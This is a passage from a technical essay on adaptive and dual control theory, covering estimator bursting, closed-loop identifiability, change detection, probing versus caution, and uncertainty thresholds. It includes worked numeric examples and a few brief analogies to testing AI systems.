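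They cancel only at the resting point. If the output moves away from r, the overestimate makes the controller push back too hard, and the deviation returns at the next step with the opposite sign and nine tenths of its size. With Åström's adaptation settings, the resting point becomes unstable once d exceeds about 0.95, and the deviations grow into a burst. The large swings provide better data, which bring the estimate back towards 1.5, so the output settles. The data then become poor again, and the error builds up until the next burst.

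Drift alone can also cause bursts, as the one-state loop in the last section showed. An estimator is vulnerable to them when the data no longer contain information about the drifting parameter. In steady cruise, for example, an aircraft's thrust equals its drag, c·v², whatever its mass m. The data keep the estimate of c current but provide no information about m, so predictions stay correct even as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. The error in the mass estimate shows up only when the aircraft next changes speed.

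*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves this for a broad class of estimators that respond to the current prediction error at a finite speed. For any limit on the drift rate, however low, there are inputs for which the prediction error keeps returning to roughly the largest signal size multiplied by the width of the set of possible parameter values. Such an input excites the plant until the estimate is right, stops while the parameter drifts to the far side of the set, and then excites the plant in the direction that exposes the difference. Slower drift only lengthens the time between these large errors. Dead zones, which help against disturbances when the plant is fixed, do not prevent them.

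The theorem concerns worst-case inputs, which may never occur in ordinary operation. But it shows why an average can be misleading. The last section's bound for a drifting plant limited the long-run average of x², which can stay small even if there are rare large bursts.

### Forgetting selectively

One way to prevent windup is the variable-direction method of Goel and colleagues, which applies the forgetting factor only to the combinations of parameters that the current data provide information about. This stops R from decaying in the other directions. However, the estimator's uncertainty also stays low for parameters that the data have not tested for a long time, such as the mass of the cruising aircraft.

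*Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors* (Lazar, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The estimator starts from a model fitted offline. At every step, both the estimate and its uncertainty move a small fraction of the way back to their starting values, so the uncertainty can never exceed its initial level and windup cannot occur. Lazar proves that the estimation error stays bounded for any sequence of inputs. The bound has one term for the plant's distance from the offline model, one for the plant's rate of change, and one for noise and errors in the model's structure.

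Lazar simulated plants that change and later change back, with little excitation. One was a nonlinear plant with one state, whose parameters changed both times while the reference was constant. Another was a wheeled robot following a figure of eight, with wheel slip and friction that appeared at 30 seconds and disappeared at 75. The numbers are median tracking errors over 15 runs:

| Estimator | One-state plant (×10⁻³): before / changed / after | Robot (cm): before / changed / after |
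|---|---|---|
| Fixed offline model | 5.1 / 46.0 / 1.8 | 0.80 / 11.32 / 0.58 |
| Ordinary forgetting | 5.1 / 8.9 / 16.7 | 0.97 / 5.41 / 2.84 |
| Directional forgetting | 5.3 / 4.0 / 4.7 | 0.94 / 5.74 / 3.40 |
| Return to offline model | 5.4 / 3.0 / 3.5 | 0.82 / 2.47 / 0.70 |

The fixed model's error rose about ninefold on the one-state plant and fourteenfold on the robot. Every adaptive estimator had a lower error than the fixed model while the plants remained changed. But after the one-state plant changed back, the estimator with ordinary forgetting had nine times the fixed model's error.

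These tests suit Lazar's estimator, since the plant returns to the model that the estimator falls back on. Lazar also tuned each estimator in simulations of the same plant change, which a designer could not do for an unforeseen change. While the plant differs from the offline model, the pull towards that model biases the estimate, and if the data stop being informative, the estimator gradually reverts to the outdated model. For a plant that keeps gaining capabilities and never loses them, the offline model would become a steadily worse fallback. Lazar also points out that the theorem bounds the estimation error, not the behaviour of the closed loop.

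A controller can also create excitation deliberately by probing the system, though this reduces performance somewhat. In *Dual Control Revisited*, Rantzer proves that one controller with a forgetting factor can safely tolerate an amount of unmodelled dynamics at least proportional to the level of excitation.

### How feedback hides the plant

Feedback can make data uninformative even when the signals are large and irregular. Suppose that the controller applies u(t) = −k·y(t) to the plant y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise. The input is then always the same multiple of the output, and the loop obeys

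y(t+1) = (a − b·k)·y(t) + noise

The data determine only a − b·k. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) use this example in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* and add that knowing k does not help separate a from b.

Suppose the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the gain is k = 0.7, so that a − b·k = 0.5. A model with a = 0.64 and b = 0.2 also gives 0.5, so no amount of data from this loop can show that it is wrong. According to the model, the plant is stable on its own and a gain of 3.2 would bring the output to zero in one step. On the real plant, a gain of 3.2 makes the output double in size and change sign at every step. If the controller is switched off instead, the output still grows, by 20 per cent per step. The wrong model predicts as well as the right one until someone uses it to change the gain. Annaswamy and Fradkov make the general point that being able to predict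 a system does not translate directly into being able to control it.

Data recorded at two gains can be used to solve for both a and b. If data recorded at k = 0.7 give a − 0.7·b = 0.5, and data recorded at k = 0.9 give a − 0.9·b = 0.3, then b = 1 and a = 1.2. But this works only if the plant did not change between the two recordings. If a rose to 1.3 before the second recording, that recording gives 0.4 instead, and the calculation returns b = 0.5 and a = 0.85. A change of 8 per cent in a therefore causes an error of 50 per cent in b.

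How much variation a loop needs depends on both the plant and the controller. *Informative data*, by Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković, derives an exact condition for a common family of linear models. Noise alone makes the data informative if the controller's rule reaches at least as far back in time as the model does, in either outputs or inputs. Otherwise, the setpoint has to vary enough to make up the difference, where a constant setpoint counts as one unit of variation and a sine wave as two. The rule u = −k·y falls one unit short for the plant above, so a constant non-zero setpoint is enough, provided the model has no unknown constant disturbance, which was the trouble in Åström's example. A standard proportional-integral controller also uses the previous output and input, so it needs no setpoint variation with a one-state plant. If the plant gains a state, the model has to reach one step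 further back, and noise alone no longer makes the data from the same controller informative.

The engineer cannot tell from the recorded data whether this has happened. Gustavsson and colleagues show that, under a fixed linear controller, a family of higher-order plants would have produced the same input-output relation. The engineer needs to know the plant's true order beforehand to check that an experiment was informative.

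Some methods fail in closed loop for a different reason. If the setpoint is constant and the engineer correlates inputs with outputs without requiring causes to come before effects, the result is the negative inverse of the controller rather than a model of the plant. But Gustavsson and colleagues show that closed-loop data need not give less accurate estimates, and that the most informative experiment may well include feedback.

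### Detecting a change

Forgetting discounts all old measurements because any of them may be out of date. If the plant changes rarely and abruptly, it makes more sense to keep old measurements until a change occurs and then discard them, which requires a test for change. A controller that stops adapting when it performs well also needs such a test to restart adaptation. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) proposes stopping adaptation in this way for controllers that damp vibrations.

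The statistician E. S. Page introduced the best-known test, the cumulative sum, in 1954. Let e(t) be the prediction error, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The test keeps a running total

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − ν)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance ν is usually half the shift that the designer wants to catch. For a shift of 1, ν is 0.5. Before the change S loses 0.5 per step on average and keeps returning to zero, while after it S gains 0.5 per step. A mirror-image total catches downward shifts. A change in a or b may leave the average error at zero, in which case the designer can feed the test with squared errors instead.

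A standard approximation gives the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. With h = 5, the test detects a shift of 1 after about 10 steps and raises a false alarm about once in 940 steps. With h = 10, detection takes about 20 steps and false alarms come about once in 140,000 steps. Doubling the delay therefore makes false alarms about 150 times rarer, which is worthwhile if the plant does little harm in the ten extra steps. Small shifts take much longer to detect. At one false alarm in 940 steps, even a test tuned to a shift of 0.2 needs about 110 steps to detect it.

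After an alarm, the controller resets R to a small value and starts learning again. The mean squared error of a directly measured quantity is then σ²/n after n new measurements. For σ = 1, that is 0.05 after 20 steps and 0.005 after 200, whereas with λ fixed at 0.9 the error never falls below 0.053. Resetting is therefore worthwhile if the dwell time, the time the plant stays in one configuration, is hundreds of steps. If the dwell time is only a few dozen steps, detection and relearning take up most of it, and a short memory works about as well.

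The test can detect only changes that affect the prediction error. Suppose that the engineer has correctly identified a = 1.2 and b = 1, and that the loop is running at k = 0.7. The plant then changes to a = 1.9 and b = 2. It now responds twice as strongly to its input and, without control, its output grows by 90 per cent per step instead of 20. But a − b·k is still 0.5, so the prediction errors are the same as before, and lowering the test's threshold will not help. The change is revealed if somebody lowers the gain to 0.4, because the model then predicts that the output will decay by 20 per cent per step, but it grows by 10 per cent. An exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence, but partial cancellations, which slow detection down, do not require one. A varying setpoint would have exposed the change, because the output's response to the setpoint depends on b·k, which has doubled.

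### Missing states and inputs

All the errors so far were in parameters that the model had. Informative data can correct those errors if enough data arrive before the plant changes again. More data do not help if the model lacks a state or an input. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, writes that a standard fitting method converges to the true plant from closed-loop data if the data are informative and the model's structure is flexible enough to describe the plant.

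The aircraft's unexpected brake panel adds b·w·v² to the drag when it is at position w. Even if the model includes this term from the start, w is zero in every flight before the panel exists, so the row and column of R that belong to b contain only zeros, and every value of b fits the records equally well. Ten thousand more hours of such flights would not help estimate b. This limit is stricter than lack of excitation, because no input can excite the panel's effect before the panel exists. Similarly, testing an AI system before an update gives no evidence about an ability that only the update creates.

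Once the panel is there, an estimator without the term b·w·v² attributes the panel's effect to c. Suppose c is 1 and b is 0.4 in suitable units, and the panel is fully out half the time and fully in the rest. At a steady speed, least squares gives a drag coefficient of 1.2. As flights accumulate, the statistical uncertainty around 1.2 shrinks towards zero, although the aircraft's actual coefficient is always either 1.0 or 1.4. If the pilot later uses the panel more often, the estimate rises, and an engineer might conclude that the aircraft's shape is changing.

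The prediction errors can help tell these cases apart. If only the parameters were wrong, refitting them on informative data leaves errors that look like noise, unrelated to earlier errors or inputs. A missing state usually leaves a pattern, such as a slow oscillation from a swinging fuel tank, and fits to different stretches of data disagree by more than the noise can explain. A short memory can hide this evidence, because the estimate of c then changes as the panel moves in and out, which keeps the prediction errors modest.

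A designer can guard against some missing states by fitting a much larger model than seems necessary. Enqvist fits a model with 150 coefficients to closed-loop data from a plant with one state and gets a fairly accurate result, while a small model that oversimplifies the noise gives a biased one. In theory, large enough models of this type can approximate any linear plant as closely as desired. But Enqvist's example uses 10,000 samples from a plant that does not change. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.99, the effective memory is about 100 samples, fewer than the number of coefficients. A model large enough that it could absorb a new state therefore needs the plant to stay unchanged for longer than a small model does.

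## Learning about the plant while controlling it

Every input to an uncertain plant both moves the plant and produces data about how it responds. The loops in the last section relied on whatever data their steering happened to produce, which was often too little. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed choosing inputs for both effects and called this dual control. His papers appeared in English translation in 1961. Åström describes dual control as "probing as well as directing".

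Probing means choosing an input partly for the information it will yield. It competes with caution, which means acting more weakly because the plant's response is uncertain. A plant with one unknown parameter is enough to show how both follow from the same calculation.

### An integrator with an unknown gain

Åström and Helmersson computed the dual control law for such a plant in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986). The plant adds up its inputs:

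y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

The noise has variance σ², and the aim is to keep the sum of squared outputs small. The only unknown parameter is b. The controller represents its uncertainty about b as a normal distribution with mean m and variance P.

Certainty equivalence treats m as the true gain and applies u = −y/m. To see what this neglects, take the expected square of the next output:

(y + m·u)² + P·u² + σ²

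The middle term comes from not knowing the gain, and it grows with the size of the input. Certainty equivalence minimizes only the first term. Minimizing the whole expression gives the cautious rule:

u = −m·y/(m² + P)

With m = 1, the cautious rule takes half the certainty-equivalent action at P = 1 and a tenth of it at P = 9. At P = 9, there is a 37 per cent chance that b is negative and the plant responds in the wrong direction. Ignoring noise, the expected squared output at P = 9 is 9·y² under certainty equivalence, y² with no action, and 0.9·y² under the cautious rule.

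After each step the controller updates m by recursive least squares, and the variance shrinks from P to P′ according to

1/P′ = 1/P + u²/σ²

An input therefore yields information in proportion to its square, regardless of its sign. With σ = 1 and P = 9, an input of 0.1 lowers P only to 8.3, whereas an input of 1 lowers it to 0.9.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The cautious rule is optimal when a single step remains. When more steps remain, a better estimate of b has a value of its own, because later inputs can use it. Write V(t) for the lowest expected cost from time t to the end. It depends on the output and on the belief, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

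V(t; y, m, P) = minimum over u of the expected value of [y(t+1)² + V(t+1; y(t+1), m′, P′)]

The first term in the brackets rewards good steering at the next step. The second depends on u partly through m′ and P′, so it rewards inputs that improve the belief. Solving the equation means working backwards from the last step, where the cautious rule applies.

Probing can improve control even over two steps. Suppose σ = 1, P = 1, the output is at 3, and m = 0, so the controller cannot predict which way the plant will respond. The cautious rule applies no input, and the expected squared outputs are 10 and then 11, totaling 21. An input of 1.2 raises the first to 11.4, but the controller can then use the plant's response to choose its next input, which lowers the second to 7.1. The total falls to 18.5, which is about the lowest possible, and the reduction would be larger with more steps remaining.

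In this example, an input of −1.2 works just as well as +1.2. The negative input is slightly better when m is just above zero and the positive input is slightly better when m is just below, so the optimal input jumps by about 2.4 as m passes through zero. Åström's slides also mark a jump in the law computed for longer horizons.

Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, prove an identity that, for a constant b, reduces to the statement that m² + P stays the same on average, whatever the input. An informative input moves some of that total from P to m². The cautious rule leaves a share P/(m² + P) of the squared output uncorrected, so learning reduces the share left uncorrected at later steps. In the example, the probe lowers P from 1 to 0.41 and raises the average of m² from 0 to 0.59.

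Probing has no value if the plant is linear with known parameters, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. Tse (1974) notes in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* that under these conditions the inputs cannot affect how accurately the controller knows the state. Certainty equivalence is then optimal. This result does not hold if the gain is unknown, because the input multiplies the gain and so affects how accurately the controller can estimate it.

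### Why the equation is so hard to solve

Even for the integrator, the Bellman equation has no known closed-form solution, and Åström solves it numerically. Rescaling reduces the three variables y, m and P to two, y/σ and m/√P, so a 128 by 128 table is enough.

This method is infeasible for larger plants. One of Tse's examples has three states, six unknown parameters and a noisy output. Describing a normal distribution over those nine quantities takes nine means and 45 variances and covariances, or 54 numbers in all. A table with only ten values for each number would have 10⁵⁴ entries. Computing each entry also requires minimizing over inputs and averaging over outcomes, because the optimal input depends on how the controller would use every possible future measurement.

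Mathematical guarantees have also come slowly. Wang and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation has a unique solution among cost functions that grow no faster than quadratically, and that standard iterative methods converge to it. Their proof covers a plant whose output depends only on the current input and constant parameters, and it replaces the Gaussian noise with noise that takes countably many values. It is still unknown how closely the resulting policies match those for Gaussian noise.

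### Turn-off

The cautious rule can get stuck. When P is large compared with m², it applies a weak input, which yields little information, so P stays large. Engineers have called this turn-off since at least Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). In the extreme case, m = 0, the input is always zero, so it yields no information however far the output drifts.

If b is constant and m is not zero, turn-off usually ends on its own, but only after one large excursion in the output. The noise pushes the uncontrolled output away from zero, and the cautious input grows in proportion to it. With m = 1, P = 9 and σ = 1, the controller applies an input of only 0.1 when the output is 1. When the output reaches 10, it applies an input of 1, which is enough to reduce P to 0.9.

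A changing gain makes this worse because P then grows whenever the inputs are too weak to limit it. Ritschel (2025) writes in *Stochastic Adaptive Control* that the cautious controller suits plants with constant or nearly constant parameters but is unsuitable for time-varying plants in general.

### A gain that drifts

Let b take a random step of variance q at every time step. The controller's uncertainty then shrinks with each measurement and grows with each random step:

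P′ = σ²·P/(σ² + u²·P) + q

If the inputs keep a constant size |u|, P settles where the two effects balance, which is where

u²·P²/(σ² + u²·P) = q

For small q, u²·P is small compared with σ², and the balance is at approximately

P ≈ σ·√q/|u|

With σ = 1, q = 0.01 and inputs of size 1, the formula gives 0.1 and the exact value is 0.105. If the inputs stop, P grows by q at every step without limit. The controller can therefore never stop probing, just as a changing plant needed persistent excitation in the last section.

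The formula can also be solved for the input size needed to reach a given accuracy. To hold P at 0.1 with σ = 1, the inputs need a size of about 0.1 if the gain typically moves by 0.01 per step, 0.5 if it moves by 0.05, and 1.05 if it moves by 0.1. Once the gain moves by about 0.32 per step, no input is large enough, because the uncertainty grows by q between measurements and P is therefore always at least q when the controller has to act.

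Ordinary regulation already supplies some of this input. A controller that knows b well mainly cancels noise. This takes inputs of typical size σ/|b|, which hold P at roughly |b|·√q. For b = 1 and q = 0.01, P is about 0.1, and caution weakens the action by only 9 per cent. Ritschel calls such learning "accidental" because the controller did not choose the inputs for it.

The trouble starts when the gain drifts close to zero. Once P is much larger than m², the cautious input is about −m·y/P, and putting this into the update shows that P falls only when

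|y| > σ·√q/|m|

With q = 0.01, σ = 1 and m = 0.02, the uncertainty keeps growing until the output reaches 5, five times the size of the noise. By then the true gain may have drifted back to a value that would make control easy, and the controller could not have detected this.

A certainty-equivalent controller fails in the opposite way. At m = 0.02 it applies −50·y. If b is actually 0.3, an output of 1 becomes −14 at the next step. The controller learns a great deal about b from this, but the control error is large. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) used a small neural network to approximate the solution of the Bellman equation for an integrator with a time-varying gain. The resulting controller performed much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent ones.

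### How much probing gains in simulations

Probing is not always worth much. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, compared several controllers over a two-step task, using 10,000 simulated runs for each case. The plant was x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + c + noise, with only b unknown. Their dual controller approximates the future cost by expanding it around a planned trajectory, which splits it into a deterministic part, a caution term that rises with the size of the input and a probing term that falls with it. The cautious controller in the comparison allows for present uncertainty but ignores future measurements. Average costs in three of the seven cases were:

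| Case | Certainty equivalence | Cautious | Approximate dual | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior mean of b is 0 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| Same plant, prior mean −0.5 | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| Different plant, first output carries no cost | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

In the first case, the cautious and certainty-equivalent controllers both began with no input, and the dual controller achieved most of the possible saving. In the second, an ordinary cautious input already provided enough information about b, so deliberate probing added almost nothing. The cautious controller came closer to the optimum than the dual controller in all six cases where the prior mean was not zero.

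The third case shows that an approximation can get the amount of probing wrong. The first output was not penalized, so experimenting carried little penalty, and the optimal first input was 0.85. The cautious controller used 0.49. The approximate dual controller used only 0.08 and performed worse than certainty equivalence. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that no method was best overall and that longer tasks would test probing better.

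Tse had already tried a longer one, on the plant with three states and six unknown parameters. The controller had 20 steps to bring the plant to a target, and the cost depended mostly on how far the plant ended from the target. When only one state had to reach its target, the average cost over 20 runs was 114 for certainty equivalence, 14 for the dual controller and 6 for a controller given the true parameters. When all three states had to reach their targets, the costs were 104, 28 and 15, in the same order.

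The certainty-equivalent controller did slightly better on the harder task than on the easier one. In the easier task it could wait until almost the last step to act, and by then it had learned little about how the plant responded to its inputs. The harder task required large inputs some steps earlier, and those inputs happened to be informative. The dual controller used more of its input energy at the start in both tasks, especially in the harder one, where accurate parameters mattered more.

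The difference in cost is too large to be due to chance over 20 runs, but the test favored a controller that learns. All the runs used the same true parameters, which were 1.3 to 2.8 standard deviations from the prior means, a combination that was very unlikely under the prior. With a better prior, the certainty-equivalent controller would probably have lost by less. The dual controller also needed 45 seconds of computing time per run instead of 6, which mattered in 1974 but hardly matters now for a plant of this size.

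### Approximate dual control

Since the exact solution is out of reach for most plants, engineers use approximations. Many of them, according to Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, start from a cautious controller and add some form of probing to it. Several of these rules take the same form on the integrator:

u = −m·y/(m² + c·P)

Setting c = 1 gives the cautious rule and c = 0 gives certainty equivalence. Ritschel describes a controller whose cost function includes a reward for reducing uncertainty, which makes c negative and the input larger than under certainty equivalence. With m = 1, P = 0.5 and c = −0.5, the input is −1.33·y. The rule fails when the uncertainty is large. For these values of m and c, the denominator reaches zero at P = 2, and the input changes sign above that.

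*Information-Theoretic Dual Adaptive Control Revisited* limits the reward so that the cost always has a single minimum, which the controller finds by solving a cubic equation at each step. On the integrator, this keeps c between 0 and 1, so the controller applies larger inputs than the cautious controller but never larger ones than certainty equivalence would. With any fixed c other than zero, the formula also gives no input at m = 0, where probing was most useful in the two-step example.

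A simpler remedy, which Ritschel also lists, is to set a minimum size for the input. By the drift formula, with σ = 1 and q = 0.01, a minimum of 0.5 keeps P below about 0.21 in the long run, whatever input the cautious rule would have given. When the output is already on target and b is 1, an input of this size adds 0.25 to the expected squared output, a quarter of the noise variance. The designer can set the minimum by weighing this increase against the accuracy of the estimate. However, the controller probes just as hard even when the information is useless.

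Other methods try to estimate what future information will be worth. In *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999) say that a successful approximation depends mainly on taking future changes in the parameters into account. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Strategy for Dual Adaptive Control* runs simulations with several ordinary controllers, records the beliefs that arise, and solves the Bellman equation only for those, which avoids tabulating beliefs that never occur. This method presumably works less well if none of the original controllers probes, because the simulations then contain few examples of what a good probe leads to.

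*Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985) describes controllers that choose among a finite set of possible plants, each with a known prior probability. The dual controller from Bar-Shalom's group performed significantly better in simulation than two controllers that learned only passively. The project also applied dual control to an interceptor pursuing a target accompanied by a decoy. The interceptor steered partly to help its sensors distinguish the target from the decoy.

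Recent work has extended these ideas to plants whose best operating point is unknown. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) minimizes the expected squared distance between the next output and the unknown optimum. This splits exactly into the distance from the estimated optimum, which the controller reduces by steering, and the variance of the estimate, which it reduces by probing, so the designer does not have to choose a separate weight for exploration. The controller estimates its uncertainty from a group of models trained together. If they all share the same wrong structure, they may well agree and cause the controller to underestimate its uncertainty.

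### Dual control without a prior

Other research plans for the worst case instead of using probabilities. *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (Rantzer, 2025) solves some dual control problems of this kind exactly, and *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an explicit formula for the optimal cost in another class. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extends the approach to a bounded set of single-input plants, where the controller knows how the states affect one another but not how the input affects them.

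The result is an explicit controller whose expected cost is guaranteed, for every plant in the set, to be at most a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance. When the data are sufficient, the controller applies certainty equivalence. When the direction of the input's effect is still uncertain, it adds a random component to the input. In Rantzer's simulation of an unstable plant with two states, the controller does nothing for the first three steps because exploring is not yet worthwhile. It then randomizes its input for one step and quickly learns the parameters.

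This is much closer to usable than a table of 10⁵⁴ entries. But the guarantee assumes that each plant in the set stays constant and that the controller measures every state. It does not cover a drifting gain, for which one well-timed probe would not be enough.

### Possibilities that the prior excludes

In the Bayesian form of dual control, the value of a probe is an average over the plants that the prior allows. A plant with a prior probability of zero contributes nothing to that average, and no amount of data can raise its probability above zero.

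Suppose a designer is sure that the integrator's gain is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, but the gain is actually −1. With σ = 1 and the output at 3, the cautious rule applies −1.8, and the output rises to about 4.8. Under both hypotheses it should have fallen, but by less if the gain were 1, so the posterior odds are now about 3,000 to 1 in favour of a gain of 1. The controller then applies u = −y, which doubles the output at every step. Each doubling strengthens the belief that the gain is 1, so the calculated uncertainty stays almost zero, as does the calculated value of any further probe.

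A separate test on the prediction errors, like the cumulative sum in the last section, would raise an alarm within a few steps. But the alarm shows only that the prior is wrong, not which experiment to run next.

A wider prior solves this problem. A normal distribution gives every range of gains some probability, including gains near −1, so a controller that started with this prior would find the right sign. The prior still gives no probability to a second state or a second input. The designer can add such possibilities one by one, but each needs its own equations. A probe's expected benefit comes from what the controller would do differently after seeing the result, and without equations neither the result nor the better response can be calculated. A vague allowance for "something else" therefore cannot guide probing. Tests of AI systems are probes in the same sense, and they face a similar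 difficulty with abilities that nobody has thought of. Minimax methods have the same kind of limit, because their guarantees hold only for plants in the chosen set.

The prior also has to include the possibility of change. If the designer sets q = 0, the variance P falls to about 0.001 after 1,000 inputs of size 1, and further probing seems pointless. If the gain then jumps, the estimate needs roughly another 1,000 inputs of that size to move halfway to the new value. A positive q prevents this, but the right value depends on how fast the plant will change, and the designer has to choose it from experience or guesswork.

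Dual control can handle changes at unknown times if the designer knows what kind of change to expect. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski studied a learning program in mazes whose barriers could move. They combined a statistical model of uncertainty about the maze with a bonus for exploring, which they derived from an approximate form of dual control. Because the model allows for barriers that move, the bonus encourages the program to go back and check whether an old barrier is still there. If the maze instead gained a second floor, and the model didn't include floors, the bonus would not encourage the program to look for stairs.

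## How much unpredictable change feedback can withstand

A dual controller probes because what it learns about the plant stays roughly true for a while. If the plant's response to its input instead changes at random at every step, probing is worthless because past responses carry no information about the next one. Control may still be possible if the controller knows how the plant responds on average. For some simple plants, theorems give the exact amount of unpredictability that feedback can withstand. Other theorems bound how much performance is lost when controlling a plant that stays bounded but keeps changing.

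### The uncertainty threshold

Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1976), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, used a one-state example to show that optimal control over an unlimited horizon becomes impossible once the uncertainty in the parameters exceeds a threshold. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, study a version in which only the effect of the input is uncertain:

x(n+1) = a·(x(n) + B(n)·u(n))

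The growth factor a is known and larger than 1. The gain B(n) is drawn independently at each step from a known distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The controller observes x(n) exactly but must choose u(n) without knowing B(n).

With the rule u = −k·x, the state is multiplied by a·(1 − k·B) at each step, so the average of x² is multiplied by

a²·(1 − 2kμ + k²·(μ² + σ²))

The best choice is k = μ/(μ² + σ²), which is the cautious rule of the last section with σ² in place of P. The multiplier is then a²σ²/(μ² + σ²). If the plant also has ordinary additive noise, the mean square stays bounded when

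a²σ²/(μ² + σ²) < 1

which is the same as |a| < √(1 + μ²/σ²). With μ = 1, the largest tolerable growth factor is about 2.24 for σ = 0.5 and 1.41 for σ = 1. With μ = 0, the controller has no idea which way its input will push, and it cannot offset any growth at all.

Ranade and Sahai prove that giving the controller memory or nonlinear rules does not raise the limit, because the best achievable reduction in one step is the same from every state and the past does not help predict B(n). Unlike the uncertainty P in the last section, which shrank as data came in, σ² is a property of the plant and more data does not reduce it. If successive values of B were related, the controller could learn from earlier ones and this threshold would no longer apply.

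Performance gets worse well before the threshold. If the additive noise has variance s², the mean square settles at s² divided by one minus the multiplier. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, that is 1.25·s² at a = 1, 5·s² at a = 2 and 31·s² at a = 2.2.

Ranade and Sahai express the limit in bits. A plant that doubles its state at every step grows by log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step, and the control capacity is the largest growth that feedback can offset. For the mean square, the control capacity is ½·log₂(1 + μ²/σ²), or 1.16 bits for σ = 0.5 and 0.5 bits for σ = 1. The formula resembles Shannon's for the capacity of a noisy communication channel, with μ²/σ² as the signal-to-noise ratio.

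The growth itself can also be unpredictable. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, consider x(t+1) = a(t)·x(t) + b(t)·u(t) + noise, where both a and b vary randomly from step to step. Linear feedback can keep the mean square bounded if and only if

E(a²) − [E(a·b)]²/E(b²) < 1

where E stands for the average. The left-hand side is the part of a's variation that a fixed multiple of b cannot cancel. If a and b are independent and the standard deviation of a is above 1, no feedback gain works, even if b is constant and known exactly. At the other extreme, if a is always c times b, the rule u = −c·x cancels the growth completely, however wildly both vary. Unpredictable growth is therefore harmless in this model if the strength of the controller's input grows in exact proportion to it.

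Ku and colleagues also warn about cost functions that discount the future, as economists' often do. With a discount factor of α per step, an optimal rule exists as long as the left-hand side is below 1/α, which is more than 1. Suppose a = 1.45 and μ = σ = 1 in the earlier plant, so that the mean square grows by at least 5 per cent per step whatever the controller does. With α = 0.9, each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, so the total discounted cost is finite. The controller that minimises this cost still lets the mean square grow without limit, so a designer who uses a discounted cost has to check stability separately.

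### Averages and typical behaviour

A system can fail the mean-square test even if its state is small most of the time. Suppose the input has its full effect half the time and no effect otherwise, and that a = 2. Under the rule u = −x, the state returns to the level of the noise whenever the input works. Ten failures in a row multiply the state by about 1,000, but the probability of this is only 1 in 1,024. The mean square still grows without bound, because each further failure quadruples x² and only halves the probability.

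Ranade and Sahai handle this by defining a whole family of capacities. For any positive number η, the controller has to keep the average of |x|^η bounded, and the capacity is the largest value, over all constants d, of

−(1/η)·log E(|1 + B·d|^η)

The mean square is the case η = 2. Rare large excursions count for more as η grows, and in the limit the state must stay within a fixed bound with certainty. The limit of the capacity as η approaches zero is the largest value of −E(log|1 + B·d|). It describes typical behaviour, because the logarithm of the state is a sum of independent terms, one per step, and typically changes at their average rate.

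The largest tolerable growth factor depends heavily on which meaning of "bounded" the designer chooses. These values follow from the formulas when B has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5:

| Distribution of B | Fixed bound, with certainty | Bounded mean square | Bounded with high probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from 0.13 to 1.87 | 1.15 | 2.24 | 3.95 |
| Normal | 1 (no growth) | 2.24 | 4.19 |

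For the uniform distribution with a = 3 and k = 0.8, the mean square of the state grows by 80 per cent per step, while its typical size shrinks by about 20 per cent per step. An engineer could accept this if large excursions did little harm. If a single large excursion would destroy the plant, only the first column offers real protection, and that protection is impossible with a normally distributed gain because B can take any value.

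Above the limit in the last column, the outcome is much worse than an infinite average. Ranade and Sahai prove that if B has a smooth enough distribution, the probability that the state exceeds any given bound tends to 1, whatever the controller does.

### What the controller knows before it acts

The limit depends on when the controller gets the value of the gain. If it has B(n) before acting and B(n) is not zero, it can apply u = −x/B(n), and the next state consists only of noise. Feedback can then withstand any growth factor, even though σ has not changed. However, the theorem puts no limit on the size of the input, and a real actuator would saturate when B(n) is close to zero. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be to measure how a new version responds before relying on any particular method of control.

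Partial information helps too. For the uniform distribution in the table, telling the controller whether B is in the upper or lower half of its range raises the mean-square limit from 2.24 to 3.22, so one bit of information adds about half a bit of capacity. Ranade and Sahai give an example where one bit of information adds slightly more than one bit of capacity, in the weakest sense of stability but not in the mean square. In that example, the mean of B is only a tenth of its standard deviation, and knowing which half of its range B is in often reveals its sign.

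Advance notice of whether an input will work doesn't help stabilize the system if the input either works fully or fails. If it fails with probability q, the condition for mean-square stability is a²·q < 1 with or without notice. The controller loses nothing by sending the full correction at every step, and knowing about a failure in advance doesn't let it correct anything during that step.

Plants with several growing states are harder to control. Arya, Chiu and Ranade (2021), in *Stabilizability of Vector Systems with Uniform Actuation Unpredictability*, study a plant with one input that pushes the state in a random direction, drawn afresh at every step. The controller sees the direction before it acts and chooses how hard to push. If m of the growth factors λ exceed 1 in size, the mean square can be kept bounded when

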